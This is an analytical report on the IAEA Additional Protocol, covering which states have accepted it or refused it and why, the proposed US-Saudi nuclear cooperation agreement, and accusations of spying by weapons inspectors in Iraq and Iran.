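The foreword to the Model Additional Protocol let each nuclear-weapon state choose which measures to accept, based on what it thought would help prevent proliferation. This makes some sense, because they are allowed to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors have no secret bomb programme to find there. These states can help more by providing information about their nuclear trade and cooperation with other countries.

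The United States accepted the full text but added two provisions, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The first, the national security exclusion, lets it exclude from the protocol any activity of "direct national security significance" and any associated places and information. The second lets it use managed access to protect the same activities when it does admit inspectors, in addition to the Article 7 grounds available to every state. The American government decides for itself when the exclusion applies. It told the IAEA that it would make "full and repeated use" of both provisions, and had already indicated that it would leave certain sites, materials and activities out of its declaration.

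So the American Protocol gives the agency almost no means of testing whether the United States is hiding something. The committee noted that there was little for inspectors to discover, and that every IAEA inspection in the country since 1993 had taken place at the American government's request, to safeguard material no longer needed for defence. The Protocol's purpose was to set an example and to share some of the commercial burden. Even so, the United States signed it in June 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009, seven years after President George W. Bush sent it to the Senate.

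China's Protocol has been in force since March 2002, according to the IAEA. The protocols of China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom deal mainly with nuclear trade and cooperation with states that do not have nuclear weapons. India has nuclear weapons but never joined the NPT, so it does not count as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty and has no comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its Protocol is even narrower, covering exports and practical matters such as visas for inspectors but not complementary access. NTI (2021), an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, notes that all six protocols, including the American one, differ significantly from the model protocol.

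States counted as having "an Additional Protocol in force" have therefore made very different commitments. Japan's protocol lets inspectors go to any building in the country to resolve a question, while India's requires it to report some exports and make inspectors' travel easier.

### From access to the broader conclusion

The broader conclusion applies to a whole country. Inspectors cannot search all of it, so the IAEA has to decide where to look. For states that already have the conclusion, the agency describes a method that starts with the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant. Analysts estimate how long each route would take, counting two years or less as near term and five years or more as long term. The agency gives the most attention to short routes and routes that involve the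 most sensitive material.

Complementary access is particularly important for the undeclared steps on these routes. Analysts at headquarters also study trade data, scientific papers and satellite images. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications of all kinds, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

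Once a state earns the broader conclusion, the agency can apply "integrated safeguards", a combination of measures that usually involves fewer routine inspections. The agency can inspect less because it is less worried about a secret plant that could process diverted material. In *UAE secures IAEA's highest nuclear safeguards assurance for fourth year* (Rasheed, 2026), the head of the United Arab Emirates' nuclear regulator presents the conclusion as proof of the country's transparency. For a country with a young nuclear power industry, a reputation for transparency may matter as much as the lighter inspections.

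The agency reassesses the conclusion every year, and a state can lose it through no fault of its own. According to the European Union, Ukraine did not receive it for 2025 because Russia's invasion prevented the agency from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The agency had found nothing suspicious there.

A state can have a Protocol in force without receiving the conclusion. In 2024, according to the IAEA, 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force received it. For another 61, the agency could conclude only that declared material had remained in peaceful use. The remaining state received no conclusion at all because it still used an outdated version of the short agreement meant for states with very little nuclear material, according to a table from JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. For the five nuclear-weapon states, the agency's findings covered ten selected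 facilities in total.

A government looking for assurance about a neighbour should therefore ask whether the neighbour has the broader conclusion, as well as whether it has signed the Protocol. The 61 states were not necessarily under suspicion, and some had only recently joined.

### How widely states have accepted it

Of the 144 states with an Additional Protocol in force in mid-2025, 138 also had comprehensive safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. The other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. More states joined in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146.

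The Protocol is close to normal practice but not universal. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* calculates that 73 per cent of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, and calls the combination the "gold standard" of safeguards. The European Union goes further and calls it the current verification standard under the NPT.

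Other governments do not accept that description. The disagreement matters because a state without a Protocol is falling short if the Protocol is the standard, but keeping all its promises if it is an optional extra. The issue arose again at the NPT's 2026 review conference, where members tried to agree on a joint document. Soldier of the Pen's *International Safeguards at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), a blog post that compares the drafts, shows that the first one called the two agreements together the "enhanced verification standard" for any state that had both. This wording was already cautious, since it implied nothing about states without a Protocol, but later drafts left it out. The last draft encouraged all states to conclude a Protocol as soon as possible but described doing so as a "voluntary, sovereign decision".

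The conference ended on 22 May without adopting any document, mainly because of a dispute over whether to name Iran. A government can therefore still turn down the Protocol without breaking the NPT.

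## Why did some states refuse or delay the Additional Protocol?

Few states with a nuclear industry have turned down the Additional Protocol. APLN's *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised*, an article from a network of Asia-Pacific security experts, reports that 55 of the 65 states that have nuclear facilities but no nuclear weapons had accepted it by August 2026. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Egypt, Syria, Brazil and Argentina had not. These states are holdouts, meaning they have significant nuclear activities but no Protocol in force.

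*Is the Additional Protocol 'Optional'?* (2011), published by VERTIC, a London organisation that studies how to verify treaties, named seven states with significant nuclear activities that had not signed the protocol: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela. The list has not changed much in the 15 years since. The seven governments gave quite different reasons for not signing.

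### Brazil

Brazil enriches uranium at Resende, and its navy is developing a reactor for a submarine. Its best-known objection is that the Protocol is unfair. Brazil complains that the nuclear-weapon states have not met their NPT obligation to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith, while inspectors have asked more and more of other states. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, the government ruled out any extension of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament.

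Many governments share this complaint but have accepted the Protocol. Hibbs notes that by 2012, 75 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had concluded an Additional Protocol. Mexico, which has nuclear power reactors and had objected to further safeguards burdens in international meetings, also concluded one.

Brazil also has technology to protect, which led to a dispute in 2004 as it prepared to start the Resende plant. The navy had developed the plant's centrifuges, and officials said the design was more efficient than foreign ones and worth protecting from industrial spies. Brazil put panels around the machines to hide them from inspectors. Some foreign experts suspected that the panels were meant to hide features copied from Urenco, a European enrichment company. After months of argument, Brazil and the IAEA agreed that inspectors would see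 the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not the machines themselves.

This could work because the amounts of uranium entering and leaving an enrichment plant have to balance. From 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium, a plant enriching to 4 per cent uranium-235 should produce about 111 kilograms of enriched uranium and 889 kilograms of waste at 0.3 per cent. Inspectors can weigh and sample all three without looking at a centrifuge. They still needed to see the pipes, because uranium fed in secretly would not appear in the plant's records.

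The Resende dispute arose under Brazil's ordinary safeguards agreement. The Additional Protocol would extend to the workshops that make the centrifuges, since a state has to declare any factory producing their rotor tubes. In 2010 Samuel Pinheiro Guimarães, then Brazil's minister for strategic affairs, warned in an article that inspectors would be able to visit the centrifuge factories, the nuclear submarine and any industrial plant that interested them, without notice. Inspectors could indeed visit the centrifuge factories, but they would normally have to give 24 hours' notice. VERTIC also had the impression that some Brazilian officials did not understand the access rules well. Article 7 of the Protocol would probably let Brazil keep the centrifuges covered during visits, because their design is commercially valuable and could help another country make material for a bomb.

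Secrets about Brazil's nuclear submarine are harder to protect, because the Protocol's grounds for managed access do not include ordinary military secrets, such as how much power a submarine's reactor produces. This gives the navy a reason to refuse the Protocol. A comprehensive safeguards agreement lets a state take nuclear material out of routine inspection for a military use other than weapons, on terms it arranges with the IAEA, and Brazil has been discussing such terms with the agency since 2022. Material set aside for a submarine would be a good source for a secret bomb programme, so the agency has a particular reason to want wider access in Brazil.

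Brazil also argues that it already has a second inspectorate, which it shares with Argentina, a neighbour and former rival. In the 1970s and 1980s both countries, under military rule for much of that time, secretly developed enrichment technology. In 1991, after both had returned to civilian government, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the IAEA also inspects both countries. Both governments say that ABACC and a treaty keeping Latin America free of nuclear weapons make the Additional Protocol unnecessary.

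ABACC is well suited to checking that Brazil's and Argentina's declarations are correct, since few people have more reason than Argentines to inspect Brazil's plants closely. It is much less able to check that the declarations are complete, because it mainly accounts for declared material and has no equivalent of complementary access. In Iraq, inspectors also counted the declared material while the government enriched uranium in other buildings.

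### Argentina

Hibbs reports that Argentine officials privately told foreign counterparts that Brazil's resistance to the Protocol troubled them, because ABACC did not provide for short-notice inspections. They were fairly confident that a democratic Brazil would not want a bomb, but thought the Protocol would give them more assurance.

Argentina publicly defended the joint position and still has no Protocol. One likely reason is that ABACC depends on equal treatment. If Argentina accepted the Protocol alone, it would open itself to wider inspection without learning anything more about Brazil. A public quarrel might also damage the arrangement that gets Argentine inspectors into Resende. Hibbs was writing in 2012 about private conversations, and views may have changed since. But if the account is right, Argentina's refusal is evidence about its relations with Brazil and only very weak evidence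 about its own nuclear programme.

### Egypt and Syria

Egypt ties its refusal to Israel, which has never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons. Egyptian officials have sometimes said they will not accept the Protocol until Israel disarms, according to Hibbs, although some diplomats say Egypt opposes in principle any further nuclear verification.

The link with Israel goes back at least to 1995, when the NPT's members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely and, to win Arab support, also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. There is still no such zone, and the Protocol is one of the few concessions Egypt has left to withhold. Egypt has stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention on similar grounds. This consistency suggests a real bargaining position, but a government with secrets in both fields would also refuse both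 agreements. The IAEA has found that Egypt failed to declare some of its past nuclear work, which makes the bargaining explanation a little harder to accept.

Syria also pointed to Israel, but less credibly. In January 2011 President Bashar al-Assad said "nobody will accept to sign" the Protocol, though according to VERTIC 135 states had signed it by that March. Assad also complained that inspectors could "come any time to check anything". VERTIC took these remarks as a sign that he had been poorly briefed.

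Syria may also have resisted the Protocol because it had something to hide. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008, and refused to let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. Even if Assad misunderstood the details of the Protocol, he had good reason to fear inspectors with a right to ask about undeclared places.

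### Algeria, Venezuela and the slow joiners

The IAEA's board approved a draft Protocol for Algeria in 2004, but Algeria took 14 years to sign it and was then slow to bring it into force. Venezuela had not begun negotiations in 2011. Hibbs describes it as one of several governments that claimed to speak for developing countries and refused more transparency without nuclear disarmament and access to nuclear technology. Cuba publicly made the same argument even though its own Protocol had been in force since 2004, so what a government says in public is not a reliable guide to what it will accept.

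Other states were late because the Protocol was not a priority. In 2012, 66 states had no Protocol in force, most of them developing countries with little or no nuclear activity. The IAEA approached some of these governments and found that they knew little about the Protocol but did not oppose it. A country with no reactors gains little from joining, but must still prepare a declaration, perhaps change its laws, and find someone to send an update every May. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States have set up programmes to help with this work.

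This kind of help seems to work, but only with governments that already had no objection. The number of states with a Protocol in force rose from 115 in 2012 to 144 by mid-2025. In 2012 Hibbs also named six states with significant nuclear activities and no Protocol: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. At least five of them still have none.

### Is the Protocol really voluntary?

States without an Additional Protocol have a good legal case that they are not required to conclude one. During the negotiations of 1996 and 1997, some governments said they regarded the Protocol as voluntary. Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA in those years, agreed, according to VERTIC. In 2000 the Netherlands and Sweden proposed that the NPT's members make it a requirement, but other states said this was premature. The final document of the 2010 NPT review conference said that concluding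 a Protocol was "the sovereign decision of any state", but encouraged all states to do so. Once a state has brought its Protocol into force, however, it has a legal duty to carry it out.

VERTIC argues that the Protocol only elaborates duties states have already accepted. Article III of the NPT requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection under "the Agency's safeguards system". That system was always expected to develop, since even the standard safeguards agreement dates from 1971, a year after the treaty came into force. The standard agreement already gives the IAEA the right and the duty to check that a state has declared all its nuclear material. It also provides for special inspections, which can reach undeclared places. In VERTIC's view, the Protocol just turns powers the agency already had into a regular procedure, and states may not choose which parts of the system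 to accept.

But a state can owe the agency a complete declaration without having agreed to let inspectors into any particular building at 24 hours' notice. As VERTIC acknowledges, legal experts in the 1990s disagreed about whether the agency needed new authority. The agency's members settled the matter by drafting a separate agreement that each state had to accept for itself, which suggests that the agreement created new duties rather than restating existing ones.

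VERTIC also points out that by 2011 almost 90 per cent of the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states with significant nuclear activities had signed an Additional Protocol. Under international law, the later practice of a treaty's members can help show what the treaty means, but only if it reflects an agreement among them. The NPT's members had agreed in 2010 that each state could decide for itself whether to conclude an Additional Protocol.

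VERTIC argues more convincingly that without a Protocol, the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. This is true whether the state refused on principle or because it had something to hide, so a state can be within its rights to refuse and still leave its neighbours uncertain. VERTIC suggested that the agency could use special inspections in these states instead. These would be lawful, but North Korea refused one in 1993, and other states might do the same.

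### What suppliers can demand

Countries that sell nuclear technology can make the Protocol a condition of trade, even though the NPT does not require it. In June 2011 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which includes most of the main exporters, agreed to ask for the Protocol before selling equipment for enrichment or reprocessing. Brazil, a member, had objected, so the rule allows a regional arrangement such as ABACC instead.

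The group had earlier considered requiring the Protocol for all nuclear trade. Opponents argued that governments forced to accept it would resent it and fail to carry it out, which would damage the Protocol's credibility. Hibbs rejects this argument because a Protocol in force is as binding as a safeguards agreement, and the IAEA can report a breach of either to its board. Hibbs is right about the law, but a resentful government could still make inspections slow and unpleasant without breaking the rules. In 2012 Australia was the only country that explicitly required a Protocol for any trade in nuclear equipment and materials.

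The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines are not legally binding, and their condition that recipients have an Additional Protocol does not apply to ordinary power reactors. Russia is building four such reactors in Egypt without requiring the country to adopt the Protocol.

The United States has been stricter. American companies can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, called a "123 agreement" after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. Menton (2026) writes in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, that Washington has required the Protocol of its nuclear partners since George W. Bush's presidency. Twenty-six of these agreements are in force, and Argentina and Brazil are the only partners without a Protocol.

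### Saudi Arabia's decade of refusal

According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade to get American nuclear technology. The talks stalled because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing.

For most of this time Saudi Arabia had little to inspect. Its one research reactor, built by an Argentine company, still has no fuel. Until 2024 the country used an outdated agreement for states with very little nuclear material, which it was slow to replace despite repeated IAEA requests. In September 2023 the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that the kingdom would "implement the full Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement" (Henderson, 2023, *Saudi Arabia Signals It Will Accept Stricter Nuclear Inspections*).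 He did not mention the Additional Protocol.

Saudi plans are much larger. The government wants two large power reactors, and the same minister said in 2023 that it intended to develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including enrichment. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said on American television that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible. That statement gave other countries a strong reason to want the Protocol in place.

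Saudi Arabia also had bargaining power. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* explains that during Joe Biden's presidency, the kingdom made nuclear cooperation a condition for normalizing relations with Israel, a step Washington badly wanted. Congress tried to protect the American position with a law that essentially requires the Protocol for new agreements, unless the president sends a report justifying its absence. Donald Trump's administration submitted such a report in November 2025.

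The two energy ministers signed the agreement in July 2026. The next day Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. In September, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) reported that the Saudis had not responded to the demand.

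The administration sent the agreement to Congress on 24 August for a 90-day review, which excludes long recesses. Two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey, introduced a resolution to block it. Zengerle's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reported on 1 December that the senators expected a vote late that week or early the next, and that the resolution was unlikely to pass both chambers. Trump could also veto it. No result had been reported by 5 December. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, expected the agreement to come into force later in December, but added that the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, could still make it difficult to carry out (*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

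### What the Saudi arrangement leaves out

Saudi Arabia and the United States negotiated a bilateral safeguards agreement to use in place of the Protocol. The IAEA would apply the agreement, which borrows a good deal from the Protocol. Saudi Arabia would have to give the agency a list of "covered sites", describe the buildings where it cooperates with the United States, report nuclear imports from the United States, and set out its nuclear plans for ten years. Inspectors could visit the covered sites at short notice and take environmental samples there. The IAEA's board has to approve the agreement before any joint nuclear work can begin.

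The important limit is that the extra rights apply only to covered sites. In an issue brief, the Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists what is missing:

- access to undeclared sites
- access to research sites without nuclear material, such as a laboratory developing centrifuges
- access to uranium mines and mills
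- sampling across a wide area

If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the two governments must consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but they do not have to let inspectors go anywhere else.

In the invented case of Norland, a shipment of centrifuge parts led inspectors to a workshop on an army base. Under the Protocol, the agency could ask to take samples there. If the base were in Saudi Arabia and not a covered site, the bilateral agreement would give the agency no right to go there. It would have to ask the Saudis to grant access voluntarily or request a special inspection.

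Coverage could also shrink over time. The Wall Street Journal reported that if a joint study does not support an American-built enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia could develop enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years. The bilateral agreement would presumably not cover that work. Menton adds that the public text leaves unclear whether inspectors could look for undeclared activities beyond covered sites, and that two accompanying letters are confidential. The critics may therefore be unaware of some protections or further concessions.

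### The case for the deal and against it

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright defended the deal as upholding "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". The department also expects it to expand American exports and create jobs. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the administration told Congress that the deal would give American industry a central role in the Saudi programme while keeping safeguards in place. Its supporters argue that if the United States withdrew, China or Russia would supply the programme with fewer conditions. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has also been encouraging. In September, Murphy (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* that Grossi expected something close to the Protocol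 on some points.

Wright's statement about standards is hard to defend, because the agreement does not require the Protocol, which is a higher standard. Wright also claimed that only two of America's nuclear partners had committed to the Protocol. Menton points out that all but two have. Wright seems to have confused the Protocol with the "gold standard", under which a partner also gives up enrichment and reprocessing. Only the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan have agreed to that. Menton accepts that this makes the gold standard a poor yardstick for judging the Saudi deal, but the Protocol on its own is a fair one.

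The argument about rival suppliers is stronger, though it applies better to reactors than to enrichment. Saudi Arabia has invited four foreign companies, including Russian and Chinese ones, to bid for its first two reactors. But neither Russia nor China has supplied it with enrichment technology, and both belong to the group whose guidelines call for a Protocol before such a transfer. The Arms Control Association notes that Russia also prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, which gives it a commercial reason not to help its customers make their own.

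Critics of the agreement come from both parties. Markey called it "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race in the Middle East". John Barrasso, a Republican senator, warned that the deal could make it harder to persuade Iran to give up enrichment. When Marco Rubio, now secretary of state, was a senator, he and Markey wrote a bill that would have required the Protocol in any Saudi deal. Trump told the IAEA's members in 2020 that all countries should adopt the Protocol.

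Much of the criticism of the Saudi agreement is about its effect on other countries. *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asks whether the United Arab Emirates might now seek looser terms. The concern is practical because the Emirates' agreement allows for revision if the United States gives a neighbour better terms. The Emirates already have a Protocol in force and would not necessarily give it up. But the next government to negotiate with Washington will know that Saudi Arabia refused the Protocol for ten years and still got an agreement.

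### Telling the explanations apart

A government may have several reasons for refusing the Protocol, and it can choose which to give in public. How it acts when its circumstances change, or how it compares with similar states, is usually better evidence of its motives than its public explanation.

In 2011 and 2012, VERTIC and Hibbs hoped that new leaders would change their countries' positions. Egypt has since had several changes of government, and Brazil and Argentina have had presidents from the left and the right. None of the three countries has brought a Protocol into force. This suggests that the objections probably have support in the ministries, the armed forces and the nuclear industry, and were not just the personal views of a few politicians.

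Other countries have accepted the Protocol despite sharing one of Brazil's possible reasons for refusing it. South Africa and Mexico complained about unequal obligations, and Germany, Japan and the Netherlands have centrifuge plants to protect. Australia has a Protocol in force and is planning to acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Brazil is unusual in having the grievance, the centrifuges and the naval programme at the same time, and the combination may explain its refusal better than any one of them. One way to test this would be to offer Brazil much stronger protection for military secrets, with no progress on disarmament. If Brazil accepted, secrecy was probably the main obstacle, but if it still refused, its argument about fairness would look more sincere.

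Syria's change of government can help test the argument that states refuse the Protocol because of Israel, since Israel's nuclear position has not changed. If the new government accepts the Protocol, that would suggest Assad used Israel as an excuse to keep inspectors away from the reactor site. A continued refusal would be harder to interpret, because the new government might have kept Assad's policy on Israel or might have more urgent things to do.

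Bargaining and hedging are both plausible motives for Saudi Arabia's refusal of the Protocol. The country could have had American cooperation years earlier by accepting the Protocol and giving up enrichment. Either it expected Washington to relax these conditions eventually, as happened, or it wanted to keep the option of matching an Iranian bomb without inspectors looking at undeclared places. The motive may become clearer once the agreement is in force, because a government that was only bargaining would then have less reason to keep refusing the Protocol, while one that was hedging would have as much reason as before. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its NPT obligations, although Saudi officials declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al-Uyaynah.

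The best sign that a state has something to hide is probably its behaviour under the agreements it has already accepted. Syria refused to answer specific questions about the building bombed at Dair Alzour, although it had a duty to answer them with or without a Protocol. Brazil, by contrast, settled its dispute with inspectors over Resende within the year and let them in.

### Does refusing mean guilt?

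VERTIC argued that states have no good reason to refuse the Protocol, because its managed access provisions already protect legitimate secrets. It predicted that other countries will conclude that states that refuse "are worried about what the IAEA will find".

Brazil replies that it has refused only additional inspection. The IAEA and ABACC both inspect its declared plants, including Resende, and its 1988 constitution allows nuclear activities only for peaceful purposes. Brazilian officials also ask why a country that gave up nuclear weapons should have to prove its innocence again to countries that kept theirs. The United States, for instance, excludes what it chooses from its own Protocol on national security grounds, and few people take this as proof of a secret violation.

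This is a reasonable answer to the charge of guilt, but it does not settle whether Brazil's declaration is complete. The constitution constrains Brazil only if the government follows it, and inspectors mostly see what Brazil has shown them. Brazil also has a history of concealment. In 1990 President Fernando Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug, apparently to test a nuclear device. It counts somewhat in Brazil's favour that the country had not yet joined the NPT and that its own president exposed the shaft.

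A rough calculation shows how much a refusal should worry a neighbour. Suppose that three of the 65 states with nuclear facilities (a guess) are hiding something, and that all three are among the ten without a Protocol. Then 30 per cent of the ten are hiding something, compared with about 5 per cent of all 65. Refusal would be a serious warning sign, though seven of the ten would be innocent. If two of the three concealers had instead accepted the Protocol to avoid suspicion, only 10 per cent of the ten would be hiding something. Accepting the Protocol does not prove innocence either, since South Korea did so with undeclared experiments in its past.

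## Have inspections been used for spying or targeting?

Iraq and Iran have both accused international inspectors of helping their enemies, and the United States has bombed both countries. The accusation combines three claims that need different evidence. The most serious is that some inspectors spied by collecting information for a government on matters outside their task. A weaker claim is that data given to inspectors reached an enemy, which can happen through a leak or ordinary reporting even if every inspector is honest. The weakest is that an attack followed inspections, which may mean little if the attacker had its own motives and intelligence.

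### American eavesdropping in Iraq

From 1991 to 1998, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. Governments could give UNSCOM intelligence, and they lent it many of its staff. Rolf Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman until 1997, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* that the UN had wanted to avoid creating a permanent bureaucracy.

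Iraq had long said that the inspectors were spies, and in January 1999 reports in American newspapers gave the charge some support. Lynch (1999) reported in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* that American agencies had worked under UN cover to eavesdrop on the units guarding Saddam Hussein and track his movements. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that American officials admitted receiving information from the inspections but called it a by-product.

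Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a longer Washington Post account from the same week. The eavesdropping began because Iraq was hiding weapons and documents from inspectors. The security forces that hid them also protected Saddam, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both. In 1995 Scott Ritter, an American inspector, proposed that Israeli intelligence supply the teams with commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved the idea in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq, and the recordings went by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. The recordings included warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were on their way. The decoding took too long to help during a visit, but inspectors learned from it how Iraq hid weapons and documents.

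In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that relayed the signals to the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service. American officials passed on what they judged relevant to Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and to Butler's American deputy, and kept the rest. They once let UNSCOM staff look at the raw material, but UNSCOM normally could not tell what they had withheld. The officials said the material they kept was of little use against Saddam's government.

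In March 1999 the Washington Post reported another operation, which is harder to excuse. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office, and hid antennas in it to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. These messages had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the newspaper's sources said UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. Butler, Ekeus and Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, all denied knowing of such an operation. A White House spokesman said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether it had acted without UNSCOM's knowledge (CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*).

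The sources for the antenna story were anonymous, but two heads of inspectorates later supported the general charge of spying. In 2002 Ekeus said that the United States had wanted to know about Iraq's security services, its conventional forces and Saddam's hiding places (The Irish Times' *America ‘exploited’ UN Iraq arms inspectors*). He was vague about whether this happened in his time or Butler's, and had some reason to be, since he had approved the scanners himself. Hans Blix, who led the IAEA until 1997 and then UNSCOM's successor, told Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2010) that some inspectors had come from intelligence services and performed "a sort of dual function". He did not know how often, but said that it "certainly happened".

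Some UNSCOM inspectors did spy, and possibly not only for the United States. Vest and Madsen (1999) write that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, also used inspectors as spies. Ritter said that nine CIA officials were on a team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it, but he did not offer proof of all his claims.

Information from the inspections also reached an enemy of Iraq, since American officials admitted keeping part of the intercepts. The inspectors had collected this information with their own equipment while looking for hidden weapons, rather than getting it from Iraq. Ekeus had warned members of the UN Security Council in early 1997 that this could happen.

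### Did the intercepts help to choose targets?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 in Operation Desert Fox. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that, according to sources in Annan's office, information obtained through UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets.

The target list fits that account. The US Air Force's *Operation Desert Fox* describes nearly 100 targets in seven categories, which included the forces protecting Iraq's weapons programmes and units of the Republican Guard. The scanners had picked up communications from much the same organisations. But American planners would have wanted to hit these forces anyway, and they also had intelligence from satellites, aircraft and defectors. The intercepts probably helped, though no public evidence connects a particular bomb to a particular intercept.

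The inspections also gave the attackers a public reason to strike. Butler reported in mid-December that Iraq had not cooperated fully. According to Arms Control Today, the US and British governments had expected this finding and had ordered the attack on 13 December, before he delivered the report. His finding was accurate as far as anyone knows, since Iraq had obstructed inspections and withheld documents. But to the Iraqi government, the inspections and the attack must have looked like a single operation, because the inspectors left the country just before the missiles arrived.

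Blix later treated Saddam's fear as reasonable. At a public event described in the IAEA Bulletin (2004), he explained that inspectors searching for banned weapons also see ordinary ones. If inspectors told foreign intelligence agencies where the ordinary weapons were, the agencies would have easy targets.

### New rules for the next inspectorate

The scandal helped end UNSCOM. In December 1999 the UN Security Council replaced it with the Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). *UN Resolution 1284* made UNMOVIC's staff international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to take instructions from any government.

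Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, set out its working rules in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections*. Governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but would get none in exchange, and one specialist would receive and assess it. Blix promised to dismiss anyone who was also working for another agency. Inspectors had a mandate to look for banned weapons, not for Saddam Hussein or Iraq's anti-aircraft guns.

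He also changed the travel arrangements. UNSCOM's teams, sometimes nearly 100 strong, had passed through an office on an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed before an inspection and debriefed afterwards. UNMOVIC used Cyprus instead.

These rules dealt with real weaknesses, but they could not remove every link between inspectors and intelligence services. Ekeus pointed out that UNSCOM's staff had already had the same contractual obligations as other UN field staff, and some had spied anyway. Blix conceded that UNMOVIC had to tell intelligence services what it was interested in, and that it probably told them what it found at the sites they suggested. Even a report that a suggested building was empty would give a service useful information.

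Dependence on foreign intelligence can distort inspections even when nobody spies. Åke Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, argues in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* that Western agencies influenced by the wish to topple Saddam kept giving UNSCOM stories of Iraqi violations. The resulting distrust made verification harder.

The new rules did not persuade Iraq to let inspectors back in. In September 2002 its UN ambassador was still using Ekeus's remarks as evidence of spying (Aldouri (2002), in *Ekeus accuses the United States of spying on Iraq*). Iraq offered to admit UNMOVIC later that month, and Blix thought the main reason was the American military build-up. His inspectors carried out about 700 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction, but the United States invaded in March 2003. No evidence of spying comparable to the UNSCOM disclosures has emerged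 about UNMOVIC's inspectors. The inspections do not appear to have caused the invasion, especially as Blix was asking for more time.

### Iran applies the Protocol twice

Iran's dispute with inspectors began because it had hidden nuclear work. In 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, and the IAEA soon learned of other activities that Iran had concealed for as long as 18 years. Under pressure from Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003 and agreed to apply it provisionally until parliament ratified it.

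Iran's parliament never ratified the Additional Protocol, but Iran applied it for about two years, giving inspectors wider access. In 2005 Iran also let them into parts of Parchin, a large military complex. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol within days. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement remained in force, so routine inspections of declared material continued.

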